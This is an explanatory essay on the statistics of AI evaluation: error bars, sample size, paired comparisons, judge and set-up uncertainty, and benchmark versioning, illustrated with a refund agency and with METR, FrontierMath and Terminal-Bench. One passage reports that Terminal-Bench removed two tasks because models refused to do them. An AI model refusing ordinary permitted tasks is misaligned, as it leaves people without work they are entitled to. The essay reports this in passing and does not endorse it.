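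METR used a partial human baseline for its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 separately estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so counting only the hours spent on successful ideas would have greatly underestimated the work.

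METR calls the estimated human cost of $2,500 per 1% gain very uncertain, but it is precise enough for some conclusions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress on the task, so they would have been poor value whatever people cost. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% with a budget of up to $10,000. If it spent the whole budget, each 1% cost about $6,700. That is more than the human estimate, but it would be less than the true human cost if that were four times the estimate. Deciding whether to replace people with that model would therefore require better data on human costs.

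Some decisions need no human baseline. A buyer choosing between two agents can compare them with each other, and a developer checking for progress can compare its new model with the previous one. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a human baseline isn't always appropriate or feasible, but want reports without one to explain why and to provide another point of comparison. A comparison between two models can't support a claim that a system matches experts or gives novices a dangerous ability, because that is a claim about people.

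## How certain is the number?

Suppose the agency tests the agent, with the vendor's set-up, once on each of 400 old claims chosen at random, and the agent gets 8 wrong. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.0% to 3.9%. That interval includes the 3% threshold, which assumes that clerks catch every error, so the result is inconclusive. The agency then tests the agent on another 1,200 claims, bringing the total to 32 errors in 1,600. The estimate is still 2%, but the interval now runs from 1.4% to 2.8%, so the agent passes.

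If the agency had known beforehand that its clerks catch only 60% of errors, the threshold would have been about 5%, and the first 400 claims would have been enough. Checking the extra 1,200 claims at $9 each cost $10,800, whereas having clerks review 200 planted errors to measure that rate would have cost about $1,800.

The "95%" means that if the agency repeated the whole test many times with new random claims, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. People often want to know instead how likely it is that the agent's true error rate is below the threshold. A Bayesian calculation can answer that if the agency states what it believed about the error rate before the test. If it considered every error rate equally likely, 8 errors in 400 claims give about an 85% probability that the true rate is below 3%, so an inconclusive result can still be informative.

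### What an ordinary interval covers

| Source of uncertainty | Example at the refund agency | Does an ordinary interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Another 400 claims would include more contested ones. | Yes, if the agency chose the claims at random |
| Run-to-run variation | The agent settles a claim correctly in one trial and wrongly in the next. | Yes, if the test runs vary as much as everyday runs |
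| Scorer error | The scoring program misses payments to the wrong person. | No |
| Set-up choices | Staff could have written a different prompt. | No |
| Gap between test and use | Customers write different claims once software pays them. | No |

Some published error bars cover even less, because they show only how much the average score varies when the same benchmark is run several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and both give the same answers on every run. Their scores never vary between runs, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

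### The standard error and its limits

Evan Miller of Anthropic brought much of the standard statistical treatment of these problems to language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from a larger, unseen population of questions. If a system gets a share p of n independent items wrong, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error (SE) is roughly how far the measured error rate, p, typically falls from the true one. For 8 errors in 400 claims, p is 2% and the SE is 0.7 percentage points. Miller's 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, or 0.6% to 3.4%.

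That interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few items or errors are very rare. If the agent had a true error rate of 2% and the agency tested only 100 claims, the agency would have about a 13% chance of seeing no errors. The formula would then give an interval from 0% to 0%.

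Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, answered Miller with simulations of tests whose true scores they knew. With 100 items, the simple 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators make by repeatedly resampling the test results, were also too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is the one in the refund example. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate r for which

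|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true rate, whereas the simpler formula uses the observed rate. If a test finds no errors in 100 claims, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. Common statistical software calculates it in one line of code, so there is little reason to use the simpler formula for a small test.

### More trials or more items?

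In its first test, the agency ran its agent three times on each of 400 claims and found an error rate of 8%. It would be a mistake to put n = 1,200 into the formula, because three trials on one claim aren't three independent claims. Miller separates the two sources of variation:

Var(estimate) = (B + W/K)/n,

where n is the number of items and K is the number of trials on each. B is the between-item variance, which measures how much the chance of an error differs from item to item. W is the average within-item variance, which measures how much results vary between trials on the same item. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. More trials shrink only W/K, while more items shrink everything.

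If the agent always fails on the same 8% of claims, W is zero and the standard error is 1.4 points however many times the agency repeats the test. If every claim has the same 8% chance of going wrong, B is zero and three trials per claim reduce the standard error to 0.8 points. The agency has to run at least some claims more than once to find out which case is closer to the truth. It can then average the trials for each claim and calculate the standard error from those 400 averages.

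Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, which makes its word choices less random, to get rid of W unless the system will also run at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. W disappears, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more trials can't reduce B.

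An agent's score can vary a lot from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score of the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A reported two-point gain may therefore be chance if each system was run only once. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across runs that began from an identical state.

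### Related items

The formulas so far assume independent items. Suppose the agency's 1,600 claims came from only 400 shops, with four claims from each. If the agent misreads one shop's receipts, it may get all four claims wrong, so the test contains less information than 1,600 unrelated claims would. For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the 1,600 claims are worth about 840 independent ones. The interval becomes roughly 1.2% to 3.2%, and the pass turns into an inconclusive result.

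When groups differ in size, evaluators can use Miller's clustered standard error, which adds up how results within each group move together:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same group, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. Miller calculated the clustered standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, it was about three times the ordinary standard error. On MGSM, which translates the same 250 mathematics problems into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test, it was only 10% larger.

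Clustered errors also need a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered errors were too small on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage. A report should state the number of groups as well as the number of items, because 1,600 claims from ten shops would provide little information about the other shops.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

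Suppose the agency tests a second vendor's agent on the same 1,600 claims, again assuming that the claims are independent. The second agent makes 48 errors, compared with the first agent's 32. The 95% intervals for their error rates are 1.4% to 2.8% for the first agent and 2.3% to 4.0% for the second. These intervals overlap, but the overlap alone doesn't show that the test is too imprecise to distinguish the agents.

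But both agents failed on 24 of the same claims. The first failed alone on 8 and the second on 24, so the agency can work with the difference on each claim. The variance of the difference in average scores is

Var(A − B) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B))/n,

where Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the two agents' scores across claims. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the agents tend to fail on the same claims. The estimated difference is one percentage point. If the agency ignored the pairing, the interval for that difference would run from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. With the pairing, it runs from 0.3 to 1.7, so the first agent probably is more accurate.

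*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes declaring a difference only when two systems' intervals don't overlap. That rule is simple and cautious, but here it would discard the most useful information in the test, which is how the two systems compare on each item. Evaluators who publish only an average and an error bar force readers into the same mistake, because readers can't calculate a paired comparison without the results for each item.

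Pairing helps most when combined with repeated trials. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that with one unpaired run each, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Either pairing the questions or averaging many runs reduces the required difference to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

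Whether to repeat runs or add items depends on what is being estimated. Wang estimated differences between models and found that run-to-run variation usually exceeds item variation in paired comparisons, so averaging runs is worthwhile. Pairing cancels much of the variation in question difficulty and leaves the run-to-run part. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated accuracy levels and found that differences between questions accounted for most of the variance on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Using the budget to ask each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a better allocation. An agency that wants one agent's error rate should therefore add new claims first, while a developer comparing two versions of a model on a fixed benchmark may gain more from repeated runs.

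### Choosing the size of the test in advance

The earlier figure of about 1,200 claims for a clear pass at the 3% threshold assumes that the agent gets exactly 2% of the test claims wrong. But an agent with a true error rate of 2% will do slightly worse than that in about half of all tests, so a test of that size would not give it a clear pass about half the time.

Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and they often aim for 80%. To show that a true rate r is below a threshold t, the agency needs roughly

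n = [(1.96 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r)))/(t − r)]²

independent claims. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True error rate | Claims needed at a 3% threshold | Claims needed at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 440 | 160 |
| 2% | 2,050 | 330 |
| 2.5% | 8,700 | 500 |

With 400 claims, an agent with a true rate of 2% has only about a 19% chance of passing at the 3% threshold, but about an 89% chance at the 5% threshold. The inconclusive first test was therefore predictable at 3%. Even with 1,600 claims, the agent had only about a two-in-three chance of passing at that threshold.

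The agency also looked at the results twice. If it would have accepted a pass after either 400 or 1,600 claims, an agent with a true rate of exactly 3% had nearly twice the usual chance of passing by luck. The agency can avoid this by fixing the number of claims in advance or by using a stricter interval at the first look. *Don't Pass@k* suggests adding samples until the interval reaches a width chosen beforehand. This is safer than stopping as soon as the result looks good.

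For comparing two systems, Miller gives the corresponding formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference on a single item. In the two-vendor example, V is about 0.02, so detecting a one-point difference takes about 1,560 claims. Without pairing, it would take about 3,800 for each agent.

Miller illustrates the formula with two models whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He concludes that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. He seems to have made an arithmetic error, because his assumptions give a V of 1/12, not 1/9, which reduces the figure to about 730. His advice is still reasonable, because real answers also vary between runs, which increases V.

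Many benchmarks are much smaller than this, and nobody can easily write another 800 expert questions. When evaluators can't add questions, they can calculate the smallest difference the test could detect and decide whether it is worth running. Repeating the runs also gets expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, apparently the one by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Those runs establish only that one system is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks.

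### Accuracy on this test, or on questions like these?

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected performance on the exact items in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all the items the benchmark could have included.

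Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may have the same best estimate, but their uncertainty differs. In the formula for repeated trials, generalized accuracy has a variance of (B + W/K)/n. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so B drops out and the variance is W/(Kn). If the refund agent always failed on the same 8% of the 400 claims and succeeded on the rest, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 92%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy could still plausibly be 89% or 94%. The agency needs to know generalized accuracy because the agent will handle new claims.

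Keller and colleagues compare the usual averages with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of model that other sciences have long used. A simple version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance that a system answers an item correctly, a is the system's ability and d is the item's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Evaluators estimate the abilities of all the systems and the spread of the difficulties together, treating each difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve. A system with an ability of 1.5 would succeed 82% of the time on an item of average difficulty (0) and 38% of the time on a hard one (2). To get its generalized accuracy, evaluators average over the whole range of difficulties. If their standard deviation is 2, the result is about 72%.

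Keller and colleagues used data from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the ordinary standard error was too large, because it counted the choice of items as a source of uncertainty. For generalized accuracy, it was valid but less precise than methods that used several trials per item, and the GLMM gave the narrowest intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard could therefore correctly rank one model above another on its own questions without showing that the higher-ranked model is better at questions of that kind.

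The GLMM also showed where the variation came from. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On word problems about tables of data, results were fairly consistent for each question but differed more between questions. On logical fallacies, the models were less consistent on each question. More trials would therefore help more on the fallacy task, and more questions would help more on the table task. On GPQA-Diamond, question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models.

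These benefits require more assumptions. The items have to resemble random draws from the population of interest, which is doubtful for a benchmark that experts wrote and filtered by hand. Their difficulties have to roughly follow the assumed distribution. The simple version also assumes that an item that is hard for one system is equally hard for another of the same ability, which would be false if one developer had trained on leaked chemistry questions. NIST describes the advantage in precision as applying to well-specified models. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but not whether the benchmark resembles questions that nobody has written.

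To estimate one agent's error rate, the refund agency needs only a Wilson interval, adjusted for any related claims, rather than a GLMM, because it can draw at random from thousands of claims. A GLMM is more useful when many systems answer the same few items several times, or when evaluators want to know which items are causing trouble. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), for example, used one to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers, with a random effect for each paper. It found no evidence of a difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and four other models. This doesn't show that they are equally good, which would require an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

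Others have extended Miller's work with Bayesian methods. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes HiBayES as modeling results in nested groups and using data from related groups to improve each group's estimate. This can help when a benchmark has only a few items in each category.

### Does higher accuracy bring consistency?

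Variation between runs makes an average harder to estimate, but it is also a property of the system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it as one part of reliability. The paper's twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and the severity of its mistakes. Princeton University based its comment to NIST on this study, which has since been extended from 14 models to 15. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

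The researchers ran each model five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that others had checked for errors. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

This score is 1 for a task if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers then average the score over tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores about 0.64 in the long run. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, although both agents have 90% accuracy.

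Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Newer models' stated confidence did match their average success rate more closely, and the most recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. But on GAIA, models didn't get noticeably better at telling which particular tasks they would fail.

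These results are a good reason to measure consistency directly, but the exact scores are less certain. With only five runs, a task that a model solves half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the metric makes erratic models look somewhat more consistent than they are. A model also scores well on a task it fails every time. The researchers tested one scaffold per benchmark and corrected a mistake in how an earlier version calculated outcome consistency. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may overstate the consistency of a system that works best at a higher setting.

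### Uncertainty that more items can't remove

Adding more items to an evaluation does not remove the scorer's errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating intervals directly from a judging model's raw marks, because those intervals describe the judge's verdicts, not the true results. Correcting for the scorer's errors changes the estimate, and the interval should be widened to account for uncertainty in the correction.

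Choices about the set-up raise a similar problem. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, quoted in Princeton University's comment, acknowledges that the analysis may not account for prompt format or environmental conditions. If the agency uses an unusually good prompt, adding claims to the test will only narrow the interval around an unusually good result. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored such choices contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

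He proposes a small pilot in which evaluators vary several choices together and estimate how much each one contributes. If the set-ups are a fair sample of those that people might use, the variance of the average score is roughly

Var(estimate) ≈ I/n + S/v,

where I is the variance due to items, S is the variance between set-ups, and v is the number of set-ups tested. (Messing's full formula also includes interactions, such as a prompt that helps only on some items.) Testing more claims reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

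Suppose each of the agency's regional offices will write its own prompt. The agency tests four such prompts on the same 1,600 claims and measures error rates of 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.3% and 3.4%. The average is about 2.4%, but with only four prompts, the 95% interval for the average across offices runs from roughly 1.2% to 3.5%. Testing the same four prompts on 100,000 claims would hardly narrow the interval. The agency could test more prompts, or it could remove the uncertainty due to variation between prompts by requiring every office to use the first one, and confirm that prompt's error rate on new claims.

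The pilot should vary more than the prompts, because the largest source of variation differs between tests. On 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice among three judging models contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the judges' disagreements over particular responses added another 16.7%. Changes in the prompt's wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with 120 times the cost would reduce it by only about another 5%. But averaging the judges' scores doesn't show which judge is right, and it wouldn't remove a bias that all three share.

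A report should give the result for the main set-up with its interval, then the results for each reasonable alternative, including any that would change the decision. Evaluators should choose the alternatives before they see the scores, and each should test the same ability as the main set-up. A prompt that tells the agent to refuse difficult claims, for example, changes the task.

The agency can calculate how large the gap between test and use would have to be to change its decision. The upper end of its interval is 2.8%. With a threshold of 5%, the error rate on live claims could be almost 80% higher than 2.8% before review became worthwhile again. With a threshold of 3%, a rate 7% higher would be enough, so the clerks' check of the first live claims would matter much more.

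## When do two scores under the same name stop being comparable?

Suppose the clerks check the first live claims and find duplicates, which the agency's test didn't include, and payments to the wrong person, which its scorer didn't catch. The agency adds duplicate claims to the test, corrects the scorer and calls the result version 2.

A year later, the vendor offers a newer agent, which gets 56 of the 1,600 claims in version 2 wrong, or 3.5%. The agent in use had an error rate of 2.0% on version 1, but it also makes 56 errors when the agency runs it on version 2. Its rate rose by 1.5 points because the test changed, so its score on version 1 can't be compared with the newer agent's score on version 2. If 16 of each agent's errors are on claims the other gets right, the 95% interval for the difference between their error rates on version 2 runs from −0.7 to 0.7 points, so there is no sign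 that the newer agent is worse.

The agency can also use the rerun to check its earlier decision to drop review. If version 2 resembles live claims more closely than version 1 does, the old agent's error rate in use was closer to 3.5% than to 2.0%. That is above the 3% threshold but below the 5% threshold, which allows for the errors that clerks miss, so dropping review was still right.

### What needs a version number

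Four things can change while a benchmark keeps its name: the items, the harness and scorer, the analysis that turns marks into a headline number, and the model behind a product name. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, has had this problem since its early days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's scores differed from Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more compute, or the scores may have differed because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch used a set of 290.

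Software developers number their releases with three figures, such as 2.1.3, and the International Network recommends the same for evaluations. The first figure (major) changes when the design changes significantly, the second (minor) with additions or adjustments, and the third (patch) when someone fixes a bug. The refund agency could apply the scheme to version 1.0.0 of its test like this:

| Change | New version | What to do about earlier results |
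|---|---|---|
| Add duplicate claims to the task universe | 2.0.0 | Rerun every agent the agency still wants to compare |
| Add 500 claims of the existing kinds, in the same shares | 1.1.0 | Run the agents on the 500 new claims |
| Replace a receipt that the agent couldn't open | 1.0.1 | Rerun that claim |
| Make the scorer check who received the money | 1.0.1 | Rescore the saved outputs |
| Correct the weight given to contested claims | 1.0.1 | Recalculate from the saved marks |
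| Fix a spelling mistake in the documentation | 1.0.1 | Add a note |

A weakness of the International Network's scheme is that a patch can require anything from a rerun to nothing. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, numbers its versions by the work each change requires. A new first number means the agents must be rerun, a new second number means their existing runs must be regraded, and a new third number means the existing results can be reused. Correcting a misleading instruction is a patch under the International Network's scheme but a major change under Terminal-Bench's, because agents might have acted differently if they had read the corrected instruction.

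Terminal-Bench's rule is more useful for a public leaderboard, where people mainly want to know whether an old score still counts. The agency cares more about whether a score still means what the agency assumed when it set its threshold. Either scheme works if the changelog records the reason for each change and what happened to earlier results.

### Bridging two versions

A bridging run tests the same systems on the old and new versions, as the agency did with its old agent. If two parts of the test changed, evaluators can change one at a time to separate their effects. Suppose the agency applies the new scorer to the old agent's saved outputs from version 1 and finds 40 errors instead of 32. The scorer then accounts for 0.5 points of the 1.5-point increase, and the new claims and chance account for the rest.

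METR changed both its tasks and its harness when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and it moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. On the new tasks, METR compared three models and found very little difference between the harnesses.

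METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 let readers follow each change. The last row comes from METR's data file as of October 2026, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Tasks | Harness | Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (170) | Vivaria | Original | 289 minutes (4 h 49 min) |
| Old (170) | Inspect | Original | 270 minutes |
| New (228) | Inspect | Original | 320 minutes |
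| New (228) | Inspect | Corrected | About 294 minutes (4.9 hours) |

The model's final score was close to its original score only because the changes happened to cancel out. Chance also contributed to the first two changes, since they involved new runs.

The agency cannot safely convert old scores by adding 1.5 points to each, because a new version can change different systems' scores by different amounts. METR's move to version 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, but lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A bridge between versions is therefore most reliable for the systems that evaluators ran on both.

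METR observes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is weak evidence that the versions agree, because those intervals account for how much the estimates could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but most tasks in version 1.1 came from the old set.

Bridging is also possible only while the old models are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It ran two models on the new tasks in the old harness before they became unavailable. The refund agency should likewise run its old agent on a new version of the test before the vendor switches that agent off.

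Readers can easily mistake a new version of an evaluation for news about AI. With METR's old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 109 days for models since 2024. The January release left the first figure unchanged, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models, and reduced the second to 89 days. Most of the difference between 196 and 89 days therefore comes from looking at a more recent period, though the blog post *METR Time Horizons* presents the much faster estimates of progress as the most relevant part of the release.

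### When only the analysis changes

The last row of the Opus 4.5 table involves the same tasks and harness as the row above it. In March, METR (2026) explained that it had found a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its program had chosen each model's horizon, h, and the steepness of its curve, b, to maximise

10 × (fit to the results) − b².

The fit scores a curve by how probable it makes the model's successes and failures, but the b² term also penalises steepness, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point falls near the longest tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve moves that point to even longer tasks. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models.

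METR recorded the correction in its dated log of updates but kept the name Time Horizon 1.1. The same model therefore has two "Time Horizon 1.1" figures, 320 minutes and 4.9 hours, and a reader needs the date to know which analysis produced each one. A new patch number would have made the two analyses easy to tell apart.

Other defensible analyses would change the figures again. METR tried several alternative curves, which lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. In one check, it counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks had kept the original curve shallow, and without them it could fall more steeply.

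Growth rates seem to depend less on the choice of analysis than individual time horizons do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. He couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

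In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal growth in hours means equal growth in ability. He fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Two trends based on the same data and expressed in the same unit can therefore give different rates of AI improvement.

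### Repairing a benchmark in use

Different repairs to a benchmark can affect old results differently, as FrontierMath shows. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. One had a faulty scorer, so Epoch rescored the answers it had saved. The other problem was itself wrong, so Epoch reran it on every model that had scored above 10%, and called the result version 1.1.4. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, each worth about two points, so even this patch could reorder models with similar scores. Two months earlier, Epoch had given models ten times as many tokens and numbered that change 1.1.0, although it could affect every problem.

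The next repair was much larger. In May, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by 12 June Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Removing problems can raise a score even if the model solves nothing new. A model that had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems would have scored 42%. If it had failed all seven that Epoch removed, the same 20 solutions would now score 49%, before counting any gains from the corrected problems. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the update raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Epoch also ran a selection of older models on the new version, so readers can compare newer models with those,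 but not with models that have only a version 1 score.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In one, the instructions asked for PostgreSQL, a database system, but the tests required the language of another system. The team ran the same combinations of agent and model on both versions, and most did better on the new one. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Under the numbering rule that Terminal-Bench has since adopted, this release would have been 3.0.

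Terminal-Bench 3.0 was far harder than version 2.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on version 2.1, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, while Terminal-Bench reports 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.0. These two scores can't show how large the difference between the models is, but anyone who saw only the benchmark's name would conclude that Astra solves two and a half times as many tasks as Sol.

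Terminal-Bench began revising its tasks continuously with version 4.0. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, that version removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours for each of the remaining 66. Each task now has its own version number, and the benchmark's version number reflects the largest change to any task. Software compares existing trials with the new version, then reruns, regrades or reuses each one, as Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains. If a release changed the instructions of five tasks and the scorers of ten, agents would need to repeat only the five tasks with new instructions. Regrading requires saving what each agent produced and running the scorer separately from the agent.

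### Models that change behind the same name

The model behind a name can change even when the test stays fixed. *Version Drift* notes that Google's "latest" names switch to each new release, whereas OpenAI offers dated versions that developers can keep using.

The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which found substantial differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, programming and medical exam questions. The researchers could see the answers but not the provider's systems, so they couldn't say whether new training, a safety rule or something else caused the differences.

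Providers can also change how they serve a model without retraining it. The International Network warns that they may compress a model to save compute or misconfigure the software that runs it. Epoch had a milder problem when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath. Repeated connection errors forced it to mark some problems wrong, but a later rerun had no such trouble. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch marked three of the 48 Tier 4 problems wrong for the same reason, so the model's score of 19% could have been as high as 25%. These cases show that a service can vary over time, but they don't show how often providers alter the models themselves.

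Even with a dated version, the refund agency should rerun a fixed set of claims, which *Version Drift* calls an anchor set, at regular intervals and after any announced change. Suppose an update causes new errors on 2% of claims and fixes old ones on 0.5%. The error rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points, and the agency would need about 860 anchor claims for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It should also run the set twice at the start to learn how many results differ when nothing has changed. Staff should compare each kind of claim separately, because an update might improve results on simple claims but worsen them on contested ones, and an average can hide this.

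### Should a test change or stay frozen?

Terminal-Bench argues that benchmarks are software and need to be maintained like other software. New agents find new shortcuts and new valid solutions, which reveal faults that no check before release could find. If nobody repairs these faults, the benchmark stays broken until models have solved all its sound tasks and everyone abandons it. FrontierMath supports this argument, since expert mathematicians had vetted its problems and 42% still needed attention.

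One reason to freeze a test is to measure progress on a fixed scale. If maintainers keep replacing the tasks that every model solves with harder ones, scores can stay level for years while models improve. Rerunning models on a changed test is also expensive. One leaderboard run of Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench used 21.6 billion tokens. Maintainers' choices can also change what a score means. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks because models refused to do them. That is reasonable in a test of ability, but it would be wrong for the refund agency, which counts refusals as failures.

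A test can still change after its files are frozen. Nine of the tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1 had broken because outside software changed after the team built them. Freezing a test also preserves its mistakes, so progress will appear to stall at the highest score that a faulty answer key allows.

*Version Drift* recommends combining a frozen anchor set with a changing set of new cases. This is probably the best arrangement for most organisations, provided they correct mistakes in the anchor set and recalculate the earlier results. METR does something similar by keeping the old Time Horizon 1.0 series on its website alongside 1.1. The refund agency could keep 900 claims fixed and replace the other 700 each year with recent ones. It would use the fixed claims to see whether the agent had changed, and the recent claims, weighted by this year's shares, to decide whether it still needs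 its clerks.

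## When should a test be withdrawn?

Two years later, the refund agency can choose among five vendors, whose agents get between 8 and 14 of the 1,600 test claims wrong. The best and worst agents both get the same four claims wrong, so the 95% interval for the difference between their error rates runs from about −0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Because this interval includes zero, the agency can no longer use the test to decide which agent to buy. It can still use the test to decide whether an agent may work alone, because the interval for even the worst agent's error rate ends below 1.5%, far under the 5% threshold.

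A test should therefore be retired only for a particular purpose, since it may still be sound for another. The agency could also enlarge the test to about 4,900 claims, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the best and worst agents, if that gap is real. A real gap would be worth $45,000 a year.

### Grounds for retirement

| Ground | How to detect it | The agency's rule |
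|---|---|---|
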